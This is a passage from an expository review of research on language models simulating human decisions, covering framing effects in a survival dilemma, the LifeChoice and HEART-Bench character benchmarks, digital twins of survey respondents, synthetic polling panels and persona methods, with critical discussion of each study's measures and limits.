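Two months earlier, Wang and Zhang (2026) had put the same game to 82 models from 11 families in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They called the safe option A and the option that can save everyone B, and asked each model 20 times at a temperature of 0.1. They used two wordings. In the personal one, they described what would happen to "you" under each choice. In the collective one, which is closer to YouGov's, they explained who would die if most people chose A and that everyone would survive if most chose B.

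| Who answered | Blue, yellow or B | Red, purple or A | Not sure or no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, red and blue | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| People, purple and yellow | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Models, collective wording | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| Models, personal wording | 4% | 90% | 6% |

The differences between the two groups of people are small enough to be due to chance. If we leave out unsure people and invalid model responses, about 77% of people chose blue, and about 77% of the models' answers to the collective wording were B. With the personal wording, the models' share falls to 5%. A researcher who had tried only the collective wording could have reported a nearly perfect match between people and models.

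The average also combines model families that answered very differently. With the collective wording, Mistral's models chose B every time, while DeepSeek's chose it in 35% of runs. Claude models gave 210 valid answers to the personal wording, all for A, and 200 to the collective wording, all for B. Because the low temperature removes most random variation, the overall share mainly reflects how many models fall on each side, and it would have been different if Wang and Zhang had tested a different mix of models.

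We can't tell from these results whether people are steadier than models, because YouGov changed only the colours and nobody in its survey saw anything like the personal wording. That wording never states that a majority for B saves everyone, so a model has to work out that its vote could help other people. Some of the shift may therefore come from missing information, although Wang and Zhang describe their wordings as logically equivalent. If they were equivalent, the change would be one of framing, meaning that the presentation differs while the options and their consequences stay the same.

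The shares also don't show what anyone would do with a real button. People who tell YouGov they would press blue risk nothing, and Wang and Zhang asked the models to choose as if each were a living person. A model that can act on its decisions might choose differently from one that only prints a letter.

As in the deer experiment, responses with reasoning differed from those without it. On the collective wording, 25% of responses with visible reasoning chose B, compared with 81% of those without it. Wang and Zhang compared existing responses instead of switching reasoning on and off in the same models, so other differences between the models could explain the gap. Still, even with the wording that produced the apparent match, the models that reasoned chose to risk their own survival for the group much less often than people did.

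## Predicting what a fictional character does at a turning point

In two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), researchers give a model a character's past and a decision point, then compare its choice with a key, the answer they count as correct. The choice can be wrong because an author or a researcher has already decided what the character does. The percentages below are therefore shares of questions that a model gets right, not choice shares like those from YouGov's button question, which had no right answer.

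### From a novel to a four-option question

*Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LifeChoice, a benchmark of 2,512 decisions from 470 novels. Each decision has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The researchers started from SuperSummary, a website where literary experts describe a book's characters, summarize its chapters and analyse its themes. They left out non-fiction, stories told out of order and very popular books. From the experts' text, GPT-4 identified a major decision for each main character, the motive behind it and the chapters that bear on it. It then found where the decision falls in the novel, so that the researchers could cut everything after that point. GPT-4 also wrote the questions.

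One question is about Jean Valjean, the hero of Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, a former convict who has become a respected mayor under a false name. A court is about to condemn an innocent man who looks like him. Valjean can:

- A: keep silent;
- B: persuade the man to run away;
- C: go to court and reveal the truth;
- D: look for a legal loophole that might save them both.

In Hugo's novel, Valjean chooses C. GPT-4 wrote the other three options, following instructions to make them reasonable choices for the character. Ten university students then scored the questions, partly on how tempting the wrong options were, and the researchers kept the questions that averaged more than 6 out of 8.

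GPT-4 also changed the dilemma. In its version, Valjean has adopted a girl named Cosette, and the other man will hang. In the novel, Valjean hasn't met Cosette by the time of the trial, and the other man faces hard labour for life. Valjean therefore has more to lose by confessing in the question than in the book, and the other man has more to lose if Valjean stays silent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that small inaccuracies may have survived their checks.

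### How much a model needs to know about the character

The text before a decision is about 150,000 tokens long, so most of the tests instead used a description of the character, some passages from the novel, or both.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that share keywords with the question | 28.0% | 28.5% |
| Passages with a similar meaning to the question | 35.2% | 35.8% |
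| A description that a model built up chapter by chapter | 48.2% | 48.9% |
| A literary expert's description | 55.2% | 56.9% |
| The expert's description and passages with a similar meaning | 60.1% | 61.1% |
| The expert's description and passages found by CharMap | 64.2% | 64.9% |

CharMap is the researchers' own method of finding passages. The model first picks out the parts of the description that bear on the decision, then searches the novel for those. For Valjean's trial, one such part is the bishop whose mercy changed him years earlier. A search for scenes like the trial might miss him. CharMap with OpenAI's o1 got the highest score, 65.3%.

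Three students who read the full text before each decision scored 92%. They answered questions about three to five characters in each of six novels they had never heard of, so this figure is based on a few dozen questions at most. With digests alone, the students scored 67%, or 72% when CharMap chose the passages, which isn't far above the models. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly lower with the full text (59.8% and 60.3%) than with a CharMap digest.

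Newer models have done better on an easier version of the task. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 87% and the much smaller GPT-5-nano scored 60%. The test used an older LifeChoice set of 1,462 decisions, and each question included a biography of the character. A small open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters scored 67% before any special training. This was above the best result in the 2025 paper, which suggests the new set-up explains part of the improvement.

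Sun and colleagues then trained the small model on LifeChoice and nine other tasks. A second model wrote critiques of its answers, and the small model learned from both its first attempts and its revisions. Its LifeChoice score rose to 80%. Some of that gain may come from learning what GPT-4's questions look like, because the training included other LifeChoice questions. The test was also fairly small, with 100 questions according to the main text and 600 according to the appendix. With 100 questions, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's score is about 7 points either way.

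### Why the motive gives the answer away

In an earlier version of their paper, *Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the LifeChoice researchers also tried telling models the character's motive. GPT-4's scores on the 1,462 decisions rose sharply:

| What GPT-4 received | Without the motive | With the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that share keywords with the question | 26.1% | 75.9% |
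| A literary expert's description | 55.2% | 90.2% |
| The expert's description and passages | 62.9% | 95.5% |
| The expert's description and passages found by CharMap | 68.0% | 96.9% |

GPT-4 did barely better than guessing when given only keyword passages. Giving it the character's motive raised its accuracy to 76%, although it still had almost no other information about the character.

The motive can have this effect because it may contain the answer. GPT-4 extracted the motives from expert analyses of the whole book, including the decision. Valjean's motive starts with his honesty and sense of justice, but it also includes his decision to turn himself in to save an innocent person. Only option C fits, and a model can find it by matching one sentence with another.

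Stating a character's motive would make the choice much easier to predict, even if the action were left out. Valjean has reasons to confess and reasons to stay silent, and it is hard to judge which will prevail. Ines wants to study architecture and also wants to protect her employees. A model given her motive, loyalty, no longer has to judge which of the two she will choose.

Xu and colleagues reasonably took the high scores as a sign that the motives were sensible. But the scores don't show that models could predict decisions well if they understood people's motives, because nobody knows before the decision which motive will prevail. The 2025 version of the paper leaves these scores out.

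The experts' descriptions may contain a weaker form of the same hint. One sample describes how a lawyer in David Baldacci's *A Calamity of Souls* sets aside his fear and takes on a dangerous case. The researchers had GPT-4 cut each description off at the decision point, but a clean cut is difficult because a description doesn't follow the order of the plot. An expert who knows the ending will also tend to stress the traits that explain it. This could account for some of the advantage experts' descriptions have over model-written ones.

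### Do models already know the novels?

A model trained on a summary of *Les Misérables* can pick C without inferring anything about Valjean. Xu and colleagues replaced names and places with placeholders to make recall harder. That may not be enough for a famous plot, since a mayor with a criminal past and a lookalike on trial are easy to recognize.

They also tested whether GPT-4 did better on well-known books by comparing 30 books of varying popularity with 30 published after the model's training data ended. Accuracy was clearly higher for books with more than 5,000 reviews on Douban, a Chinese review site. Below that number it was about the same as for the new books, so they used 5,000 reviews as the cut-off for LifeChoice.

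This is reasonable evidence that remembering the books helped that model little, but the samples were small and Douban reviews mainly reflect which books Chinese readers know. A novel with few reviews there could be famous among English readers, and every book in LifeChoice has a published study guide that recounts its plot.

The low scores with keyword passages are also evidence against recall, because a model that recognized many of the books and remembered their plots should have scored much higher than 28%. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the first fifth of the earlier text for 40 characters, its accuracy was again close to 25% for most of them. A fuller description might still make a book easier to recognize, so these results don't rule out recall in the higher scores.

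Books that were too new for GPT-4o may well be in the training data of 2026 models such as GPT-5.4, and so may LifeChoice itself, which has been public since 2024. We can't tell how much of GPT-5.4's 87% comes from memorization.

### Eleven characters in the same situations

Invented characters avoid this problem. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 11 of them, based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, one character scores very high and another very low, and the eleventh is in the middle on all five. Claude models wrote each character a personality profile and then 1,000 memories spread over ages 6 to 50. Experts reviewed all the profiles and the few dozen memories that automated checks couldn't settle.

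All the characters face the same 64 scenarios. In one, you are a schoolchild about to present a group project that you did almost alone. A teammate has left the group's model of the solar system on the bus and begs you to tell the teacher that the cleaners broke it. The teacher walks in and asks where the model is.

Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed an answer for each character in each scenario, using the character's full profile and relevant memories. Three researchers in psychology or neuroscience compared the proposals without knowing which model wrote which. If all three researchers accepted the same proposal unchanged, it became the answer key. Otherwise, a senior professor chose, edited or rewrote an answer, or dropped the question. This left 673 of the 704 possible character-scenario pairs.

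The wrong options in each question are the correct answers for three other characters, so on average an answer appears once as the right option and three times as a wrong one. A model that always picks the answer it ranks highest in a scenario, regardless of the character, will be right about a quarter of the time, even if its ranking is sensible.

Models knew the character's occupation but not the personality profile. In the main test with memories, they also received the 30 memories most similar to the scenario, all from before the character's age in it. The best model was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash:

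| What Gemini 3.8 Flash received | Accuracy on all 673 questions |
|---|---|
| Occupation only | 25.9% |
| Occupation and memories | 64.9% |
| Occupation and personality profile | 73.0% |
| Occupation, profile and memories | 77.7% |

The profile alone was more useful than 30 memories, which makes sense because the memories are only indirect evidence of what is in the profile. Even with both, the model's answers differed from the answer key on more than a fifth of questions.

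All 16 models that Peng and colleagues tested scored between 24% and 30% without memories. Adding memories improved every model's score, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 51.4%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 42.5% and GPT-5.4 mini reached only 33.0%. Two other ways of storing and retrieving the memories gave similar results.

Four psychology students answered 150 of the questions with the same 30 memories and no profile. They averaged 80.8%, compared with 64.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same questions. The true gap could plausibly be from 7 to 26 points. The students had an advantage because they saw all the questions and could notice when one character's answer reappeared as an option for another. Still, the memories held information that the models failed to use.

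Gemini models came top, and they led the other models by 18 points even on questions whose keys came from Claude or GPT. They led by 22 points on questions whose keys came from Gemini models, but the difference between the two leads could be due to chance. Their lead therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from Gemini models having proposed 74% of the answers that became keys.

### Memories from the wrong character

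Peng and colleagues also changed whose memories the models received, using 176 of the questions:

| Memories supplied | Average of 16 models | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The character's own, chosen for the scenario | 42.6% | 67.0% |
| The character's own, chosen for another scenario at a similar age | 37.1% | 60.8% |
| The character's own, chosen at random | 36.7% | 58.5% |
| Another character's, chosen for the scenario | 23.5% | 28.4% |

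Models given another character's memories predicted choices no better than chance. The character's own memories helped even when they were unrelated to the scenario. Models must therefore have used something general about the character, rather than just finding a similar event and repeating what the character did then.

An average slightly below 25% is about what we would expect if models followed the wrong memories as faithfully as the right ones. Each question includes the answers of three of the ten other characters. If the memories came from one of the ten at random, that character's answer would be among the options 30% of the time. Suppose models then chose it 42.6% of the time, their usual accuracy, and split the rest evenly. They would pick the correct option in 19.1% of those questions and in 25% of the others, so overall accuracy would be

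0.30 × 19.1% + 0.70 × 25% = 23.2%.

With only 176 questions, though, we can't distinguish this from plain guessing.

Some characters were much harder to play than others. With memories, the models averaged 58% for a highly conscientious project manager, but only 28% for both a freelance programmer with very low conscientiousness and a shopkeeper who distrusts anything new. This may be because the models' default behavior is closer to the project manager's. If so, a high score may reflect the default as much as the persona.

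### What counts as the right answer

Neither answer key records what real people choose. In LifeChoice, the correct answer is the choice the author wrote for the character. Hugo may have had Valjean confess because it suited Valjean's character, but the plot also depended on him losing his comfortable life. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an author's plan can lead to illogical choices.

GPT-4 picked the decisions in LifeChoice and was told to pick only those with a reason that appears earlier in the book. LifeChoice should therefore contain few turning points where a character surprises the reader, so scores on it probably overstate how well models predict characters' decisions in general.

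In HEART-Bench, the answer key records experts' judgements about which answer best fits a character's profile. A separate team chose answers without seeing the key, and all three members picked the keyed answer on 89% of 176 questions. But agreement about what fits a profile isn't evidence of what a real person with those traits would do. The experts chose each answer for its consistency with the profile, so the characters never act out of character, which real people sometimes do.

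The options don't always differ in what the character does. In one question, all four have a very introverted game developer file the same complaint with the housing bureau. In the correct option, the complaint is brief and polite and mentions preparing the papers alone. In the others, the developer recruits allies, moralizes or blames someone, so a model that picks one of them has chosen the right decision in the wrong tone.

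The human scores on these benchmarks measure how well students predicted what a character would do. Nobody asked the students what they would do themselves, so the scores aren't human baselines in the sense used for the bakery. A reader can be sure that Valjean will confess and equally sure that they would stay silent in his place. Even if a model scored 100% on LifeChoice, we couldn't learn from its score how people divide over Valjean's choice. Researchers who simulate real people can at least check their simulations against a record of what each person chose.

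Narrative video games could supply this missing comparison, because thousands of players face the same decision as the same character. Micu's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *ChatGPT*, gave five chatbots 12 choices from *Life is Strange Remastered* and *Detroit: Become Human*, five times each. It classifies the answers by ethical theory but doesn't compare them with players' choices, although both games show players what share of others chose each option. In a trial run, the chatbot Grok identified the story as coming from a game and mentioned later events in the plot. Micu therefore told the chatbots not to search the internet for the correct outcome, but a model could still reproduce it from its training data.

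## Standing in for real respondents

Researchers who simulate a real person can check the model's answer by asking that person the same question, which they can't do with a fictional character like Valjean. A synthetic respondent is a model that answers a survey as a member of some population. Market-research firms already sell panels of them.

A few personal details barely helped GPT-5.4 predict which life story a respondent would choose. A digital twin, which draws on one person's own answers or interview, is a fairer test of whether a model can predict an individual's choices.

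### Twins built from 500 answers

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins of people who had spent about 145 minutes answering more than 500 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with one person's complete answers in its prompt, about 128,000 characters. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and gave the twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

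Accuracy in this study isn't the share of exact matches. It depends on how far apart the two answers are:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the person's answer and the twin's) / (width of the scale).

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The researchers also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same.

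| What GPT-4.1 received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.014 higher than GPT-4.1 scored when given no information about the person. The difference in accuracy between the full record and the 14 demographic facts could be due to chance.

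The full record improved the correlation more, though 0.197 is still weak. At that level, the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation among people (0.197 squared). Some of that 4% doesn't come from personal information. Participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model responded to those differences, which is why the correlation is above zero even with no persona.

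### How accuracy can be high when correlation is low

Suppose four bakery owners rate how willing they are to sell, from 1 to 7, and a researcher builds two sets of twins.

| | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owners | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Twins that all answer 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Twins that answer one point too high | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 1 |

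Both sets of twins miss by one point on average, so they are equally accurate. But if every twin answers 4, the answers give no ranking of the owners, while answers that are all one point too high still rank them perfectly. A hotel group needs a high correlation to decide which owner to approach first, and accuracy to predict what one owner will say.

When respondents' answers cluster around the middle of a scale, a model can score well on accuracy by always giving a middling answer. Personal details can then improve how well the model ranks respondents without bringing its answers much closer to theirs. For one outcome, feeling a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

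### Five distortions

Peng, Gui and colleagues describe five ways the twins misrepresented people. One is that the twins stayed too close to the model's default, which the researchers call insufficient individuation. With all scales converted to 0–1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the person's but only 0.175 away from the answer GPT-4.1 gave with no persona. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

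The twins' answers were closer still, at 0.132, to those GPT-4.1 gave when it had only the demographic facts. The researchers interpret this as stereotyping. Some closeness is unavoidable because the full record includes those same facts, but the result suggests that the hundreds of other answers in the record changed the twins' behaviour surprisingly little.

The twins were also more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The researchers call this representation bias.

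The twins' answers were ideologically biased. Compared with the people they represented, twins more often answered that others can be trusted, and their answers showed more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring and of targeted advertising.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. On questions with a correct answer, twins tended to answer correctly even when the person didn't. They also didn't show some familiar human biases, except where the training data probably described them. For example, people tend to stay with a preselected option. The twins did so strongly in a classic experiment on this effect but not in a newly designed one. Success on famous experiments is therefore poor evidence that a twin will work on a new question.

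The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but none did better overall than GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Models released since then may do better, but the records also limit the result because they contain little useful information. A conventional statistical model trained on the same records, plus up to 650 people's answers to each new question, still had a correlation below 0.29. The twins never saw those answers, and the statistical model needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy, so the twins did extract useful information from the records.

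### The earlier simulation of 1,000 interviewed people

An earlier study had been more encouraging. In 2024, Park and colleagues published the first version of their simulation of 1,052 Americans, whom an AI interviewer had questioned for about two hours each. They reported that the simulated twins scored 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. This score is the twins' accuracy divided by how consistently the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the twins got right. A score of 100% would mean that a twin matched a person's answers as often as the person's own later answers did.

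The study's current version gives enough figures to show what this division does:

| Prediction | Exact matches | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and a survey | 72.8% | 92% |

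Adjusting scores for people's inconsistency is reasonable, but predicting the most common answer for everyone already gives a normalized score of 75%. Using the interview raises exact matches by 10 points over that baseline, or by about 13 points when the twin also has the survey.

That is still a much larger improvement than GPT-4.1 got from the full record. We can't compare the two studies directly because they used different models and measured accuracy differently. The kind of question probably matters too. Park and colleagues predicted answers about politics, religion and family from an interview and from other answers about similar subjects. They removed closely overlapping questions, but a person's view on one moral issue can still reveal a lot about their view on another. Peng, Gui and colleagues mostly asked about things that the record didn't cover.

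Results from games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, fit this explanation. Twins that had the survey and a two-hour interview about the participant's life missed participants' choices by 0.29 on average, no better than the 0.27 for twins that had only demographics. Participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21.

Richer records also reduced distortions across the whole sample. The interview and survey together closed about half of the gap between demographic simulations and people on eight such distortions, including compressed variation and exaggerated links between attitudes. But they didn't make the twins' choices in the games any less rational.

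### Inferring a view and predicting how it changes

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested these two abilities separately. They collected questionnaires and interviews from 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where), and turned them into 1,742 test items.

In 356 of the items, the model reads part of someone's interview and infers what they currently think, for example whether more accurate technology would make them more or less supportive of cameras. In the other 1,386, the model predicts how the person would respond to a new situation. For example, it predicts how they would rate the cameras from 1 to 10 if operators kept the footage for only two days and checked it only after a problem, and how much privacy would matter to that rating. The researchers count an answer as correct if it is within two points on a 10-point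 scale or one point on a 5-point scale.

| | Current view | View in a new situation |
|---|---|---|
| The same people two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Best system on each task | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o with the interview | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o with demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |

The best systems came within about 7 points of people's own consistency when inferring a current view, but fell 17 points short in a new situation. When GPT-4o was given people's demographics but not their opinions, it did worse than always giving the most common answer.

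Most mistakes came from failing to predict that a person would change their mind. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether a view would change, but 89% of the time about the direction of change. Longer interviews didn't help with new situations.

The models also generalized poorly from one topic to another. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o a person's interview on one topic and asked about another, its accuracy fell to 58.6% for current views and 44.6% for new situations, not much better than with demographics alone. In HEART-Bench, by contrast, even unrelated memories helped models predict a character's choice. This may be because the benchmark's invented characters follow their personality profiles in every situation, while a real person can be cautious about cameras and relaxed about zoning.

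The human consistency figures come from only 13 people, so they could plausibly be about 5 points higher or lower. The new situations were also hypothetical, so the changes in view that participants reported may differ from how their views would change if a city actually installed cameras.

### When individual errors don't cancel out

A pollster can get the overall share right even when some twins are wrong. For example, if the twins wrongly predict that 20 bakery owners will sell and that 20 others won't, the mistakes cancel out. But this works only if the mistakes go in both directions, and a model's biases shift many answers the same way. The average answer of the GPT-4.1 twins differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error Peng, Gui and colleagues would expect from surveying ten people.

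Pew Research Center, a large American polling organization, tried the method on members of its own survey panel. According to *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026), Pew gave a model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers, then had it complete new questionnaires as that person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated panelists estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), they also made some opinions look almost universal and tended to exaggerate differences between groups. Giving the model people's earlier answers therefore didn't prevent the kind of false unanimity seen when a model chooses to sell the bakery 97% of the time.

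Wang and colleagues examined where the differences between simulated groups come from. They prompted 14 models with eight of a person's earlier answers and either that person's own demographic record or that of a randomly chosen participant. If a model given a Republican's answers and a Democrat's record responds like a typical Democrat, it is relying more on the demographic record than on the person's earlier answers.

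Sorting the answers by the record in the prompt showed more group differences than sorting them by who the respondents really were. Survey firms often validate synthetic panels by checking that they reproduce known group differences, but a model can pass that check by following the labels in the prompt.

Even with the correct records, the models made groups look too similar. They preserved differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but reduced or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin.

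### Worse than giving every group the average

Pew found exaggerated group differences, while Wang and colleagues found compressed ones. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) suggests both can be right. It compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, and found that the models exaggerated differences on some topics and compressed them on others. The models rarely identified which groups differed most. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

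Overall, the models' answers for each group were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. That average comes from the real survey, so it has the right overall level. Suppose 55% of older people and 45% of an equal number of younger people would sell the bakery, making the average 50%. Using the average for both groups is wrong by 5 points each time. A model that estimates 65% and 55% gets the difference between the groups exactly right but is wrong by 10 points each time. A model can therefore be less accurate than the average because it gets the overall level wrong, the group differences wrong, or both. The models also rarely found which groups differed most, so the level can't be the whole explanation.

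*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) avoids the problem with levels by training a model to predict only how far a group departs from a reference distribution. The training data were more than 12 million published answer distributions for groups in about 40 European countries. On opinion surveys from the same series as the training data, the model got the direction of group differences right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did about as well without this training, and were more accurate than the trained model on new questions. So current models can predict some of the ways groups differ, at least in surveys like these.

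Benchmark results across many models are less encouraging. On SimBench, even the best model that Hu and colleagues tested could reproduce the distribution of people's answers only to a limited degree. Scores rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of model size. But the models were worse at simulating specific demographic groups, which is what companies buy synthetic panels to do.

Synthetic surveys may fall short partly because models' answers don't reveal all the information the models contain. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang read opinions for 22 demographic groups from the models' internal activity instead of from their answers. This improved the match with human answer distributions by 52 to 66%. A model can also forecast a population's answers better than it can imitate them, so the quality of a synthetic survey depends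 partly on how researchers question the model.

### Samples that agree with themselves

A synthetic survey can also be wrong in the same way every time. CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), in *Consistently Wrong*, summarizes an experiment by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, who repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They collected a new human sample each week and produced 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, in one of three ways:

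| How the respondents came about | Average consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| The model wrote a whole batch from one prompt | 0.59 |
| The model wrote respondents one after another | 0.75 |
| The model first wrote a varied set of personas, then expanded it | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

The persona method was almost as consistent as surveying new groups of people. But in nearly all the synthetic conditions, average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50. Better methods of generating respondents greatly improved consistency but improved agreement with people much less. If a company ran the synthetic survey twice and got the same result, that would be little evidence that its customers would answer the same way.

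### Replacing a list of traits with a life story

A typical demographic persona for Ines would say that she is a 46-year-old woman who owns a bakery. A backstory would also describe her father's stroke and the degree she never finished. Moon and colleagues hoped that such details would produce more varied and realistic answers than a list of traits. Their method, Anthology, has four steps:

1. A model writes many life stories in response to an open prompt such as "Tell me about yourself."
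2. With each story in the prompt, a model answers multiple-choice questions that reveal the narrator's probable age, income and other traits.
3. The researchers select stories so that the mix of narrators matches the population they want to study.
4. They put the survey questions to the selected narrators.

With Anthology's backstories, pretrained models matched the distribution of human answers up to 18% better than with simpler persona prompts. The typical improvement was smaller, and because the result applies to pretrained models, it doesn't show that a backstory would help a chatbot as much.

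Later versions use longer backstories. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), a pretrained model answers a series of interview questions instead of one. Each new prompt includes all the earlier answers, which keeps the life story consistent, and a second model rejects poor answers. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) uses the same approach to create Democratic and Republican personas. *Anamnesis* (2026) turns the method into an open-source platform with a ready-made collection of backstories.

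These interviews use questions from the American Voices Project, which Park and colleagues also used with real people. But the narrators are fictional, so we can't use a backstory to predict what any particular person would choose. At best, the choices of many narrators will divide in the same proportions as a population's. Backstories can also make simulated people less consistent from one run to the next, as Bang and colleagues found.

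### Which uses the evidence supports

The case for synthetic respondents is strongest when researchers want to choose between drafts. In a preregistered test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) had simulated respondents answer 22 candidate questions. The ranking of the questions by average answer correlated 0.71 with the ranking from real people. The simulations also predicted which questions would divide people, and in which direction, for three of the four group differences tested, the exception being political ideology. In an earlier pilot, they got the direction of ideological differences right on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than the 16 expected by chance.

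Models show a similar strength in product tests. Suchecki and Florès describe a method from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive in which a model comments freely on a product idea and software converts the comment into a rating. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products, the method reproduced people's ranking of the ideas at about 90% of the reliability of human retests. The 90% is another normalized score. A good ranking is still useful to a company that will discard most of its ideas, even if the predicted ratings are too high.

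Estimating how many people hold an opinion is harder, because the percentages have to be right as well as their order. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found that several synthetic samples preserved much of the ordering across age and education groups in a European survey about AI. But a sample can get the order right and still be far off on the percentages, and attitudes to specific uses of AI at work were especially hard to reproduce.

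Companies that sell surveys have published evidence on both sides. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes a test led by the London School of Economics, with support from Electric Twin, which sells synthetic data. The researchers surveyed 7,755 people through seven sampling services and found that AI results can fall within the range of the human ones. But two of the samples consisted of people recruited on Facebook and Instagram, and if results vary widely between services, almost any estimate could fall within their range.

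Election results provide a clearer standard. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic polls with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The synthetic polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and the averages missed it by 6.4, on a measure that gives large errors extra weight. Verasight sells surveys of real people, but its result suggests that synthetic polls can give a rough estimate on a familiar partisan question. Its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reaches a similar conclusion about overall results on a few prominent political questions, but finds systematic errors on almost everything else and in results broken down by group.

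The case against synthetic respondents is therefore strongest when they would replace a survey of specific groups, particularly groups that pollsters already struggle to reach. A health agency that used them to learn what unemployed people need would be relying on them where Ratto found them least accurate. A twin built from a long interview can give a reasonable estimate of a person's attitudes when these are close to ones the person has already expressed, but the evidence doesn't support using it to predict how that person would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

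Better records also create a privacy problem. In the Pew data that Wang and colleagues used, 0.1% of respondents had a unique combination of four demographic facts, 18% had a unique combination of eight survey answers, and 90% were unique when the two were combined. Yet adding the demographic record barely improved predictions of individual answers. It did improve the open models' overall estimates, but most of that improvement remained when the researchers substituted a census record or an invented persona. A survey firm that wants only an overall estimate may have little reason to give the model each person's real record.

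Pew Research Center objects that the point of polling is to ask real people what they think, and higher accuracy wouldn't remove that objection. There is also a practical problem, because a twin predicts an answer from what someone said in the past. A pollster who used twins to find out whether last week's news changed anyone's mind would be relying on the ability that was weakest in HugAgent.

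## Giving the same model different personas

When a synthetic survey goes wrong, researchers can't easily tell whether the personas, the questions or the model caused the error. They can isolate the effect of the persona by keeping the model and the dilemma the same and changing only the character the model plays. If a model usually chooses to sell the bakery when playing a progressive owner and to keep it when playing a conservative one, the persona caused the difference. Researchers also need answers from real progressives and conservatives to find out whether the two groups differ in the same way.

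### The Moral Machine

Several of these experiments borrow their dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. For example, the car might have to kill either an elderly pedestrian or a young passenger. The dilemmas test nine preferences: for sparing more characters over fewer, humans over pets, the young over the elderly, women over men, fit people over large people, high status over low status, pedestrians over passengers, and the lawful over the unlawful, and for inaction over action.

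Researchers express each preference as an average marginal component effect, or AMCE. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines this as the average change in the probability of a choice when one factor changes and the others stay the same. If people spare a character 30% of the time when the character is elderly and 70% when the same character is young, the AMCE for age is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. A value of zero would mean that age makes no difference, and a negative value would mean that people favour the elderly. As with choice shares, very different populations can produce the same AMCE.

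### Seven pairs of opposites

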